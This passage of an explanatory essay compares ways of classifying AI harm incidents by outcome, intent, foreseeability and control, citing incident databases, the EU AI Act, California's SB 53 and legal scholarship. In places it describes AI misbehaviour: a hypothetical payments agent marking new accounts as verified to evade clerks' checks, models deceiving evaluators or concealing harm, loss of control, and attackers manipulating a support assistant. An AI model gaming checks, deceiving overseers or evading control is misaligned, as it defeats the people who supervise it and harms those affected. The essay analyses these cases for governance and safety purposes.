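Sorting by outcome also treats victims with the same losses alike. A debtor who borrowed from her sister to avoid arrest owes the same amount whether the collector ordered the threats or never read them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm whether it was accidental, negligent, malicious or produced by an institution. A record limited to deliberate harm would leave out most of the debtors in the story, though their losses were the same.

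The outcome test is most useful for diffuse harm that nobody intended, because it doesn't require finding a person who meant to cause the total harm. The OECD's definition covers a series of events and the interaction of several AI systems, and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a similar idea on ten incidents. In a case of psychological harm, each interaction with the AI was too minor to trigger escalation, but together they were serious enough.

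### Judging cause and harm

These schemes still require interpretation, first because they must exclude harms unrelated to AI. Atherton and McGregor apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If a company leaks its employees' data because ordinary access controls failed, the leak is outside the database's scope, even if the company collected the data for an AI project.

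Other schemes have different rules for how directly an AI system must cause a harm for it to count. Suppose a frightened debtor borrows her brother's rent money and he then loses his flat. The OECD's definition could include his loss because it covers indirect harm. CSET's definition requires a direct link to the system's behaviour, which might exclude his loss.

The but-for question can also make the classification depend on intent again. The collector who ordered the threats might have typed them himself without an agent, so his debtors might have suffered much the same harm without AI. The collector who never read the letters would probably not have written any threats. Applied strictly, the question could exclude the deliberate threats and include the careless ones, though the letters are identical. An editor would probably include both, since the guide explicitly covers malicious use.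 But answering the question still requires guessing what each collector would have done without the agent, which depends on what he wanted.

*Designing escalation criteria* found that the but-for question could not be answered for single interactions in the psychological harm case or for individual items in a case of cumulative deepfakes. Assessing the events as a group solved the problem of scale, but somebody still had to decide which ones belonged together.

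Deciding what counts as harm also takes judgment. Atherton and McGregor exclude "ordinary friction", such as a chatbot going offline and annoying thousands of people, but an unjustified account suspension may count as harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a view on which losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. On that view, an agent that ignores an order to stop has already done harm, even if it then only finishes a spreadsheet.

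Some categories of harm imply a purpose. Abercrombie and colleagues' political type includes the "manipulation of political beliefs", and most people would not describe influence as manipulation unless somebody was trying to exert it. The OECD's list includes breaches of certain laws. Where such a law requires intent, whoever classifies the event has to consider intent.

Severity scores require further choices. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents, with ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and "inferred" harm, which is assessed from the information about the incident. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a scale whose highest level includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, and a global loss of privacy. Treating the lower limits for deaths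 and financial losses as equivalent would value a death at $100,000. The scale presumably isn't meant to set a monetary value for each harm, but any ranking that combines different harms has to compare them somehow.

A scale can also miss harms that people consider severe. *Designing escalation criteria* found that neither the deepfake incident nor the psychological harm incident reached level 4 in any single category, although regulators had treated both as severe.

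Testing can reduce these disagreements. Abercrombie and colleagues had their working group make more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, measured how much the annotators agreed, and revised the definitions where they disagreed. They expect agreement to improve but never become perfect. These disagreements are probably still easier to settle than disputes about a stranger's state of mind, because everyone can look at the same published evidence.

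### Failed attempts and near misses

A fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father to demand a ransom, but the father's phone battery dies before he can send any money. Nobody lost anything, so a strict outcome test has nothing to classify, even though the fraudster will probably call someone else.

Record-keepers can reply that their schemes cover more than completed harm. The OECD has a category for hazards, the AI Incident Database has one for near harms, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the level of risk that must have materialised as a choice for the system's designer. This is a good reply, but what gets recorded still depends on each scheme's exact rule. If a built-in filter on a company's AI system blocked 10,000 attempted scams, the AI Incident Database would normally record none of them, and it would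 still record none if the number of attempts doubled and the filter held.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) includes blocked attempts in its severity scale for AI agents that attackers have tried to manipulate. Level 0 means no harmful effect, and level 1 means that a control blocked the agent's harmful action. Levels 2 and 3 are for completed actions that affect only the current user, with reversible actions separated from irreversible ones. At level 4 the effect reaches someone else, at level 5 the agent gains extra privileges, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful completed actions. The scale records that an action was blocked but not how much harm it would have done, so an agent stopped from deleting one draft gets the same level as an agent stopped from deleting a hospital's records.

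A second score for potential harm would distinguish them. In *Designing escalation criteria*, a vulnerability in a platform for AI agents rated 2 to 3 for the harm it had caused, but 4 to 5 for the harm it could have caused if someone had exploited it. This second score is useful, but it is a prediction. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains potential harm in terms of probability and severity, and nobody can observe either in an event that didn't happen.

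### Luck

The agent in the blocked-folder example left customers' records open to strangers, with a 30% chance each night that somebody would read them. A strict outcome test would find no leak on the nights when nobody did, even though the agent did the same thing every night.

Luck should matter for some purposes, such as compensation. A customer whose records were copied by a stranger needs it, but a customer whose records nobody read may not. Luck also affects the results less over many events. After 1,000 nights there would be about 300 leaks, and the outcome record would give a good estimate of how dangerous the agent was.

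Sorting by outcome alone doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose 100 companies each run a system with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance that they all avoid one for ten years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If they did, a regulator who relied on the record could easily conclude that the systems were safe. No one can rerun the decade to get a better average.

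### Dispositions that have done no harm yet

Sorting strictly by outcome also misses a system that would cause harm in situations it hasn't encountered yet. The AI Incident Database generally excludes failures that occur only in testing, so a model that tries to deceive its evaluators would not normally appear there as an incident.

The OECD again answers with its hazard category, which can include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. A dangerous tendency that researchers discover could therefore count as a hazard before it hurts anyone. But to decide whether it could "plausibly" cause harm, they have to predict what the system would do, and the outcome test was supposed to avoid that kind of question.

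Tests of dispositions have problems too. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", their term for supporting evidence with serious limitations. None of the studies had high external validity, meaning strong grounds for expecting the results to hold in real use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about newer ones.

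That is a reason to keep recording outcomes, but Uuk and colleagues warn that monitoring incidents is not enough either. After the most severe kinds of loss of control, people might be unable to detect the event, trace it to its source or recover from it. The outcome test would then be least reliable for the most serious harms, since a system that was good enough at concealing harm would have no recorded incidents.

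### Matching remedies to causes

Two events can do the same damage but need different remedies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental loss of control, as when AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally undermines human control. It recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidental loss and escalating responses for adversarial loss. A circuit breaker can stop runaway trading programs because they don't act to avoid tripping it. An adversarial system might stay just below the limit or disable the breaker.

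A defender of outcome sorting can point out that the size of a response often depends on the size of the harm. The same paper proposes three classes of response, scaled to severity. Emergency workers also have to act before they know what caused the harm, and some safeguards, such as relief valves, work whatever the cause.

A record can also include the cause of a harm even if the harm is sorted only by outcome. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory fields include severity, the type of harm and how the AI system was related to the incident, while wrongful use has an optional checkbox. Recording the cause in this way is the best answer to the problem of remedies, but anyone who uses the form to choose a remedy is no longer sorting by outcome alone.

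### A fraud and a fault

Adversaries, unlike ordinary faults, can respond to a repair, and this difference can matter a lot. Suppose a payments company loses $100,000 a month to fraudsters who use cloned voices to impersonate its customers and have money sent to accounts the fraudsters control. It loses another $100,000 a month because its own AI system misreads account numbers on scanned invoices and pays strangers.

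The company introduces one fix for both problems. Before any payment goes to a new account, a clerk calls the customer on the phone number in the company's records. This cuts the losses from each route by 90%, to $10,000 a month.

After two months the fraudsters get around the check by first impersonating a customer to change the phone number on file, so that the clerk's call goes to them. The new method takes more work and brings in $70,000 a month, 70% of what the old one did before the fix. The invoice software keeps making the same mistakes, and the clerks still catch 90% of them.

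| Period | Losses from the fault | Losses from the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the fix | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each of the first two months after it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Each of the next ten months | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Total for the year after the fix | $120,000 | $720,000 |

In a ledger that recorded only outcomes, the two problems would rank equally before the fix. They would still rank equally two months later, and the fix would seem to have worked just as well for both. Over the whole year, however, the fraud costs six times as much as the fault.

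The difference could change whether a company should buy the fix. Without it, each problem would cost $1.2 million over the year, so the fix saves $1,080,000 on the fault and $480,000 on the fraud. If the fix costs $600,000 a year to run, a company with only the fault should buy it, but a company with only the fraud would lose money on it.

Making the check stricter wouldn't help much either. Once it blocks 90% of the old route, fraudsters gain by switching to any other route that brings in more than $10,000 a month (ignoring the cost of switching). If it blocked 99%, that threshold would fall to $1,000. The company would do better to protect the telephone numbers as well, and it might think of this sooner if it asked what a fraudster would try next.

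The ledger records the new losses from the third month, and if it lists them by route, the company will see where the money is going, but only after someone has lost it. However, even if the company knows that a loss is deliberate, it can't tell from that how large the next one will be. If the best alternative route had brought in only $5,000 a month, the fraudsters would have had no reason to switch to it, and the two columns might have stayed equal.

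Faults change too, for example when a supplier redesigns its invoices, but not in order to get around a fix. An AI agent with a goal may change for that reason. Suppose the company's system pays the wrong accounts because its training rewarded it for clearing invoices quickly, and the clerk's calls now slow it down. It might learn to mark new accounts as already verified so that nobody calls. The human-intent test would group this agent with the faulty software, since no person intended the wrong payments, but the losses it causes could come to look much more like those the fraudsters cause.

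## Legal tests based on foreseeability and control

When a payments system learns to avoid its clerks' checks, a court that looks only for intent will find nobody who wanted the wrong payments, and the losses alone won't show whether the company was careless or unlucky. Judges had the same difficulty with factories, ships and employees long before AI, and they often ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and whether somebody could have prevented it. Lawmakers and legal scholars are now adapting these questions to AI.

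### What the EU means by misuse

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider (roughly, its developer) meant it for, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". *Whose Risks Count?* used the Act's terms to code incidents.

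Neither definition mentions motive. Suppose a hospital system suggests diagnoses, and its instructions require doctors to examine the patient before accepting one. At the end of a long shift, a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion without an examination. He had no wrongful purpose, but he skipped the examination deliberately, so his use of the system wasn't an accident, even if the wrong suggestion might count as one. The provider could still have predicted that tired doctors would do this.

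Malicious use can be just as predictable, so the term covers some fraudsters as well as tired doctors. That makes sense for a provider deciding what to guard against, but less sense for someone classifying harms afterwards, who would have to put both in the same category.

Providers also write the intended purpose themselves, so a company could label its chatbot "for entertainment only" and then describe every medical question as misuse. The foreseeability clause limits this tactic, since anyone could predict that people will ask a chatbot about their health.

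CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* raises the possibility that one employee's use of an AI system in recruitment, without managers' knowledge, could make the employer a provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of one. A rejected applicant might discover the use through a data request before the managers do. On that reading, the company's legal position would depend on what the employee did with the system, whatever the managers intended.

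### Risky agents without intentions

The Act's terms mainly set out what providers should plan for. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) consider what courts should do once harm has happened. Many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. If an AI program has none, a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program.

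One proposal would apply to AI two devices that courts already use for people and corporations. Under the first, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under the second, they would ignore intention and compare conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would owe reasonable care. Where the law already holds humans to a higher standard, as it does trustees, anyone who uses AI for the job would have to meet that standard too.

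The program is never the responsible party. The people behind it can be liable for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for hosting it when a reasonable person would know it may cause harm.

Ayres and Balkin argue that tests of a person's actual state of mind exist mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors of online threats to show that the defendant understood he was frightening people, because otherwise cautious people might avoid lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution.

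A developer that fears defamation claims could make its model refuse every question about politicians, including fair ones. Ayres and Balkin answer a related worry, about the rights of listeners, by pointing out that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker because people want to hear him. But the developer here is only careless, and American law protects a newspaper that makes a merely careless mistake about a public figure. So their rule has a drawback, even if they hope a negligence standard is flexible enough to limit it.

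Their treatment of defamation shows how several people can be responsible for one harm on different grounds. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to somebody, they compare the chatbot to a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing and filtering. Designers are also responsible for foreseeable misuse, because any reasonable designer knows that some users will try to defame people. A user who writes a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with malice. The same lie can therefore involve both a malicious user and a negligent designer, so a court does not have to classify the harm as either misuse or accident.

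Ascribed intentions are less useful for classifying harm. In the blocked-folder example, the leak was a side effect for the first agent and the goal for the spy, but it was foreseeable for both, so both would be presumed to have intended it. The difference may not matter to customers seeking compensation, but it would matter to an engineer choosing a remedy.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a narrower approach that uses a set of factors to decide when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents kept to goals and formed strategies. Like Ayres and Balkin, they don't think this requires making the system a legal person.

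### Who could have prevented it

Classifying harm by who controlled the agent, instead of by intent or outcome, could backfire, as Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. Under ordinary agency law, which governs people who act for others, a principal has less liability for a more independent agent. Kolt quotes another scholar's warning that operators could then escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

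He prefers to allocate liability according to each actor's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence includes an actor's access to safety test results, its ability to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial resources.

In the debt-collection chain, the developer had the test results and could have retrained the letter agent, so it had the greatest ability to prevent the threats. The agency could have switched the agent off, while the clerk could only have set a later deadline. But if the developer is a struggling start-up and the clerk works for a large bank, the resources criterion points to the bank, even though its clerk did very little wrong. Kolt doesn't explain how to weigh one criterion against the other.

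Asking who could have prevented a harm helps classify it, but asking who can pay for it isn't much help, since the kind of harm doesn't change when a rich company is involved. The prevention test also leads fairly directly to a remedy, and it covers control that an actor had but chose not to use. It should also cover information that an actor could have obtained but chose not to, because otherwise a developer could reduce its share of liability by not running tests.

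Kolt looks to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, to determine when liability arises. It makes principals liable for wrongs they authorised and for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, but limits liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict. If courts keep the limit, owners may be liable for fewer harms the less predictable their agents are, but if courts drop it, careful owners may be liable for harms they could not have foreseen.

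The standard of care creates a similar problem. Human agents with special skills owe more care, so an AI agent built for medicine or law would face a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that this could discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to companies that would do it less safely.

### A stand-in for intent

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want to infer something like intent from how people designed a system. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user asked for something lawful.

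They propose that courts examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

- goal-directedness, as a stand-in for intent
- predictive processing, meaning its ability to estimate likely results before acting, as a stand-in for foresight
- safety architecture, as evidence of how much care its makers took.

A reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training, might be evidence of a goal. If a developer wrote one that rewarded getting around copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A reward for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might instead suggest recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content.

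Mukherjee and Chang compare this to the doctrine of collective corporate knowledge, which adds together what a company's employees know. A federal appeals court endorsed the doctrine in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. In the earlier example, a court using it could conclude that the tester and saleswoman's employer knew enough to predict the agent's abuse.

The comparison is weaker for intent, because the passage Mukherjee and Chang quote from the case concerns only knowledge. The doctrine also applies only within a single company, so it wouldn't combine what the developer, the collection agency and the lender knew. For such chains, Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of the interactions among people, organisations and AI systems, which a court could use to apportion fault.

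Mukherjee and Chang's account of foresight also needs a limit. If a system's log contains a prediction that a conversation would distress a user, the developer can hardly claim to be surprised. But they also count knowledge "embedded" in training data, and data drawn from much of the internet includes descriptions of almost every harm. This could make nearly everything foreseeable unless courts restrict the idea, and Mukherjee and Chang leave its exact boundaries to them.

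For care, they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the collection agency $20,000 a year to have someone read every letter before it goes out, and that an episode of threats would cost debtors $150,000. If the chance of an episode is 10% a year, the expected loss is $15,000, and the agency is not negligent. If the developer's tests put the chance at 50%, the expected loss is $75,000, and it is. The agency could have learned the higher figure by asking for the results.

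Common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device, in that case radio receivers on tugboats. The companies Krueger worries about, which cut corners because their rivals do, could not prove that their conduct was reasonable just by showing that their rivals did the same.

### California's incident classes

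California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, turns some of these ideas into reporting duties. The legislature's findings mention the familiar pair of "malicious uses and malfunctions", but the law does not sort incidents that way. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the largest models must report four classes of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
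2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three classes require actual harm, as the outcome test does. The fourth does not, and is closer to the system-goal test because it depends on what the model was using deception to do. No class requires proof that a person intended anything. For example, the first covers stolen weights whether the thief was a spy, an employee or perhaps the model itself.

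The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or engage, without meaningful human oversight, in conduct that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly refers to actions by AI agents that "would be illegal if performed by humans".

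This comparison still raises the question of what the model intended, because the crimes on the list depend partly on intention. For example, someone who takes an umbrella she honestly believes is hers is not a thief. To apply the clause, an investigator therefore has to imagine a human with a particular state of mind, which the law does not specify. The obvious choice is a human with the aims and knowledge that the model's behaviour suggests, but that means applying the system-goal test again.

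The clause's list of crimes also leaves out manslaughter. If an unsupervised agent killed sixty people through behaviour that would be gross carelessness in a human, the clause would not cover it. The deaths might still count as loss of control, a term left unexplained in the law's definitions.

### An unforeseen crash and a predictable price rise

In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise began a routine pull-over manoeuvre after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath. Mukherjee and Chang recount that the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the crash as a side-on collision. The manoeuvre was meant as a safety measure, but Cruise had apparently not designed it for this situation.

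Pricing programs present the opposite problem. Mukherjee and Chang cite experiments, published in 2020, in which such programs consistently learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. If fifty sellers who know about this research each install a program from a different developer, each can foresee the result but does not control the other forty-nine programs.

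| Test | Cruise's manoeuvre | Fifty pricing programs |
|---|---|---|
| EU terms | intended use, so not misuse | intended use, so not misuse |
| Ayres and Balkin | negligent if a reasonable designer would have prepared for it | each program presumed to intend the higher prices |
| Kolt | Cruise could have changed the software | each seller could have changed only its own program |
| Mukherjee and Chang | little sign of foresight, but evidence of weak safety design | an ordinary goal of making money, perhaps with foresight in the logs |
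| SB 53 | outside the law, which covers frontier AI models | no listed crime, whatever the loss |

Even if nobody at Cruise foresaw the harm, most of these tests depend on whether they should have, and a person ending up under a car after a crash is not a far-fetched possibility. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a harm, tests based on reasonable care classify it as a blameless accident. Kolt's approach could still identify someone to compensate the victim if courts stopped limiting liability to foreseeable harm. Under SB 53, an unforeseeable disaster would fall outside the second class however many people died, although it might belong in the third.

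The Cruise case also shows a risk in using a system's predictions as evidence of foresight. The car predicted badly, which would help its maker if predictions were the only evidence. A developer shouldn't benefit from building a system that fails to notice danger, so a court would have to give more weight to the safety design.

With the pricing programs, the harm is easy to foresee but very hard to control. A careful seller could switch off its own program, but the market price might barely change. If one company had supplied all fifty programs, Kolt's approach would quickly identify that company, because it could alter every copy. With fifty suppliers, the harm looks structural, and perhaps only a regulator can do much about it.

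Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always with human officeholders who could be questioned or replaced under the law. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. A court applying a test of control would then have to look back to whoever launched the agent, if that person can be identified.

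### Judging foresight after the fact

A general objection to these tests is that people judge foreseeability when they already know what happened, which makes the harm look more predictable than it did beforehand. A small change in the estimated probability can change the verdict. With the collection agency's figures, not reading the letters becomes negligent once the chance of an episode exceeds $20,000 / $150,000, or about 13%. A jury that has heard from forty frightened debtors only has to raise its estimate from 10% to 14% to find the agency negligent. Hindsight is also a problem for Großmann, who recommended the approach of negligence law to avoid judging alignment in retrospect.

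Defenders of foreseeability can reply that investigators should rely on what people and systems recorded before the harm. Mukherjee and Chang compare an AI system's logs and risk scores to the internal safety reports that courts have long accepted as evidence against manufacturers. SB 53 will help with the largest models because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Investigators can then compare a disaster with the risks the developer expected.

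Records made in advance reduce the problem, but people still choose which ones to look at. Suppose a system logs 10,000 warnings a year, and five of them precede real harm. A court that sees only one of those five will think the developer ignored an alarm, even though only 1 in 2,000 warnings comes true. The developer may still be at fault. If each harm costs $10 million, the expected loss per warning is $5,000, so a developer that could have checked each one for $50 should have done so.

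## How incident databases record intent

People who classify incidents for public databases usually have only news reports from which to judge whether anyone intended the harm, whereas a court can make a developer hand over its logs and test results. Several research teams have written rules for judging intent and applied them to real records.

### Expected or unexpected

CSET coded 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database with an early version of its taxonomy. The database's *CSETv0* page gives three labels for an incident's "probable level of intent".

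| Label | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | the harm very probably came from the system acting unexpectedly | 72 |
| Unclear | the evidence is contradictory or too thin | 24 |
| Deliberate or expected | the system very probably acted much as somebody responsible for it expected | 4 |

Despite its name, the field records what people expected from the system, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose an employer knows that its hiring software marks down older applicants but keeps it because it is cheap. Even if the employer has nothing against older people, the label is "deliberate or expected" because the employer expected the bias. If the employer had never noticed the bias, the same rejections would be labeled an accident.

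This rule works better than the strict human-intent test for the debt collector who saw the threats and didn't care. He expected the threats, so he gets the same label as the man who ordered them. Like Chocron and colleagues' taxonomy, the rule works less well for outsiders, because it considers only the people with operational control over the system. If a stranger tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customers' addresses, a coder could record the theft as an accident.

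The "unclear" label is useful because it shows how uncertain the classification is. The share of incidents that were deliberate or expected could range from 4%, if every unclear incident was an accident, to 28%, if none was.

The coders were unsure about harm more often than about intent. When they recorded whether an incident had caused harm or only come close, they chose "unclear" for 44 incidents. This is a problem for the argument that incidents should be sorted by outcome because outcomes are easier to establish. The coders may have been unsure partly because many of the harms were very small. They rated the overall severity of 46 incidents as negligible, and it can be hard to tell whether a minor inconvenience happened at all. A news report may also show clearly that a system behaved strangely without describing what happened to the people it affected.

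Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work before publication. The published totals use the reviewed classifications, so they don't show how often the two annotators first disagreed about intent. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* cover selected fields from a later version of the taxonomy, including the system's autonomy and the basis of any discrimination, but not intent.

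### Six ways to cause harm

For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) at CSET studied more than 200 incidents in detail and identified six mechanisms by which AI systems lead to harm. She then tested these categories on a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database.

She counts three mechanisms as intentional:

- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
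- AI misuse: a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice model to produce hateful speech in celebrities' voices.
- Attacks on AI systems: somebody attacks the system itself, often to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results. A program that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas made wrong calculations for more than 19% of them.
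- Failures of human oversight: people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes don't.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does damage in the setting where somebody has put it.

The intentional mechanisms differ in whose intention matters. In harm by design, the developer and the user usually both intend the harm, while in misuse only the user does, and in an attack only the attacker does. This solves the problem of the chatbot thief, whom Hoffmann would record as an attacker even though the company was innocent. However, her intentional mechanisms cover more than misuse in the sense of a wrongful purpose, because harm by design includes weapons that armies may use lawfully.

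AI failures were the most common mechanism in the sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built a model for harm or a user had misused an ordinary one. If a fake nude image appears online, for example, somebody obviously made it on purpose, but outsiders usually can't identify the model used. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a government could ban an app built for such images but would probably not ban a general image generator that a few people abuse.

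Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum, with many cases of negligence or "reckless disregard" between the obvious extremes. Classifying these cases with certainty would require knowledge of how developers and deployers made their decisions, which outsiders generally lack. She therefore treats a borderline case as unintentional unless there is evidence that it was intentional.

The rule avoids accusing companies without evidence, but it can also raise the count of unintentional incidents. Hoffmann reports that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, but some may be classified that way only because nobody could prove intent. Under the same rule, CSET would have counted its 24 unclear incidents as accidents, raising its accident total from 72 to 96.

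### Hard cases

Starbucks used software that set employees' shifts based on predicted customer numbers. Workers' hours changed constantly, often at short notice, and their incomes became unstable. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm, and so as unintentional, because the company probably did not adopt the software to cause hardship. Under CSET's earlier rule, however, the label would be "deliberate or expected" if the software scheduled people much as the company expected. The two schemes can therefore give a case different labels even when coders agree on all the facts.

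Hoffmann treats the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India differently from Starbucks. They are accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products, which she classifies as harm by design. The counterfactual definition of intention supports her distinction, even though the marketplaces presumably wanted money and cared no more about making their rivals suffer than Starbucks did about causing its employees hardship. A marketplace that rigs its results gains partly by taking sales from rivals, so their loss is a means to its profit. Starbucks, by contrast, would have saved just as much if its employees had not minded the changing hours.

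NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, is harder to classify. Many American states require doctors to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients who need the drugs go without. Hoffmann lists this under failures of human oversight. But a doctor who refuses a prescription may know that the patient will be in pain, and another doctor under the same legal pressure would probably refuse too. The case has elements of oblique intent and structural risk, which her table doesn't include.

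The same category includes an English test for people applying for British visas. The testing company used voice-recognition software to catch people taking the test for others, and over three years it flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The company invalidated a result only if two members of staff agreed, yet they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas as a result. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much, which would make the harm unintentional. But a reasonable person would surely have wondered why nearly everyone seemed to be cheating. This looks like negligence, and the "unintentional" label groups it with errors that nobody could have foreseen.

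### Risks that writers describe

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), at MIT and elsewhere, collected descriptions of 1,725 risks from 74 documents for *The AI Risk Repository*. They coded those with enough detail by which entity causes the risk, whether it does so intentionally, and when.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
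| Timing | after deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is not expected. As in CSET's early taxonomy, the test is whether the outcome was expected, rather than desired, so a man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money would be killing the passengers intentionally because he expects them to die. "Other" covers risks whose description doesn't clearly specify intent, including those that could arise intentionally or unintentionally.

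Slattery and colleagues also cross the three questions with one another. Their published cells add up to about 23% of the risks for people causing harm intentionally and about 20% for AI systems causing it unintentionally. Malicious users and malfunctioning systems therefore make up less than half of the risks in these documents. People causing harm unintentionally, for example by choosing poor training data, account for another 9%.

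AI systems causing harm intentionally make up at least 8%. This category looks like the system-goal test, but its definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. Slattery and colleagues include an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive among their examples of intentional risk. If a system developed its own reasons for deceiving people, that would presumably be intentional too, but only the first case needs a remedy aimed at the programmer.

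The repository also sorts risks by subject, and some of these subjects settle the question of intent while others leave it open. The category for malicious actors covers disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and fraud, all of which people commit on purpose. Other categories mix different kinds of intent:

- Privacy: a model may leak personal data that it memorised by accident, or a company may deliberately use one to infer people's secrets.
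- Overreliance: a criminal may exploit a user's trust in a chatbot, or the user may simply trust it too much in a medical emergency.
- Loss of autonomy: people may choose to hand their decisions to AI systems, or the systems may take control away from them.
- Governance failure: rules may fall behind the technology because officials are slow, or because somebody wanted them to.

Someone who knows only that an incident involved privacy therefore knows very little about intent.

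The percentages measure what writers chose to discuss, not how often each kind of harm happens. Slattery and colleagues also have not formally tested whether outsiders would apply the categories the same way.

### The provider's purpose

*Whose Risks Count?* combines three databases into a collection of 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. For each incident, coders judge whether the use that led to the harm fits the system's purpose as the provider presents it, so they do not have to guess anyone's intent.

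The label is "within purpose" if somebody used the system for its evident purpose, even if an error, bias or bad design caused the harm. It is "misuse" if somebody used the system in another way, and the coder must say whether the deployer, a user or a third party did so. "Unclear" applies only if the records don't show how people used the system. Coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the records. They must not judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which the codebook leaves to lawyers.

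Coders also cannot rely on the databases' own entries for a system's purpose, because in cases of misuse these often record what the misuser wanted. A database might, for example, give the purpose of a voice-cloning program as "impersonating relatives to obtain money". A coder who copied this would conclude that the fraudster had used the program as intended and so had not misused it.

Databases can also differ over who the deployer is. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, but *Whose Risks Count?* treats only Meta as the deployer. Anyone who classified this incident by the deployer's intent would get a different answer depending on the record they used.

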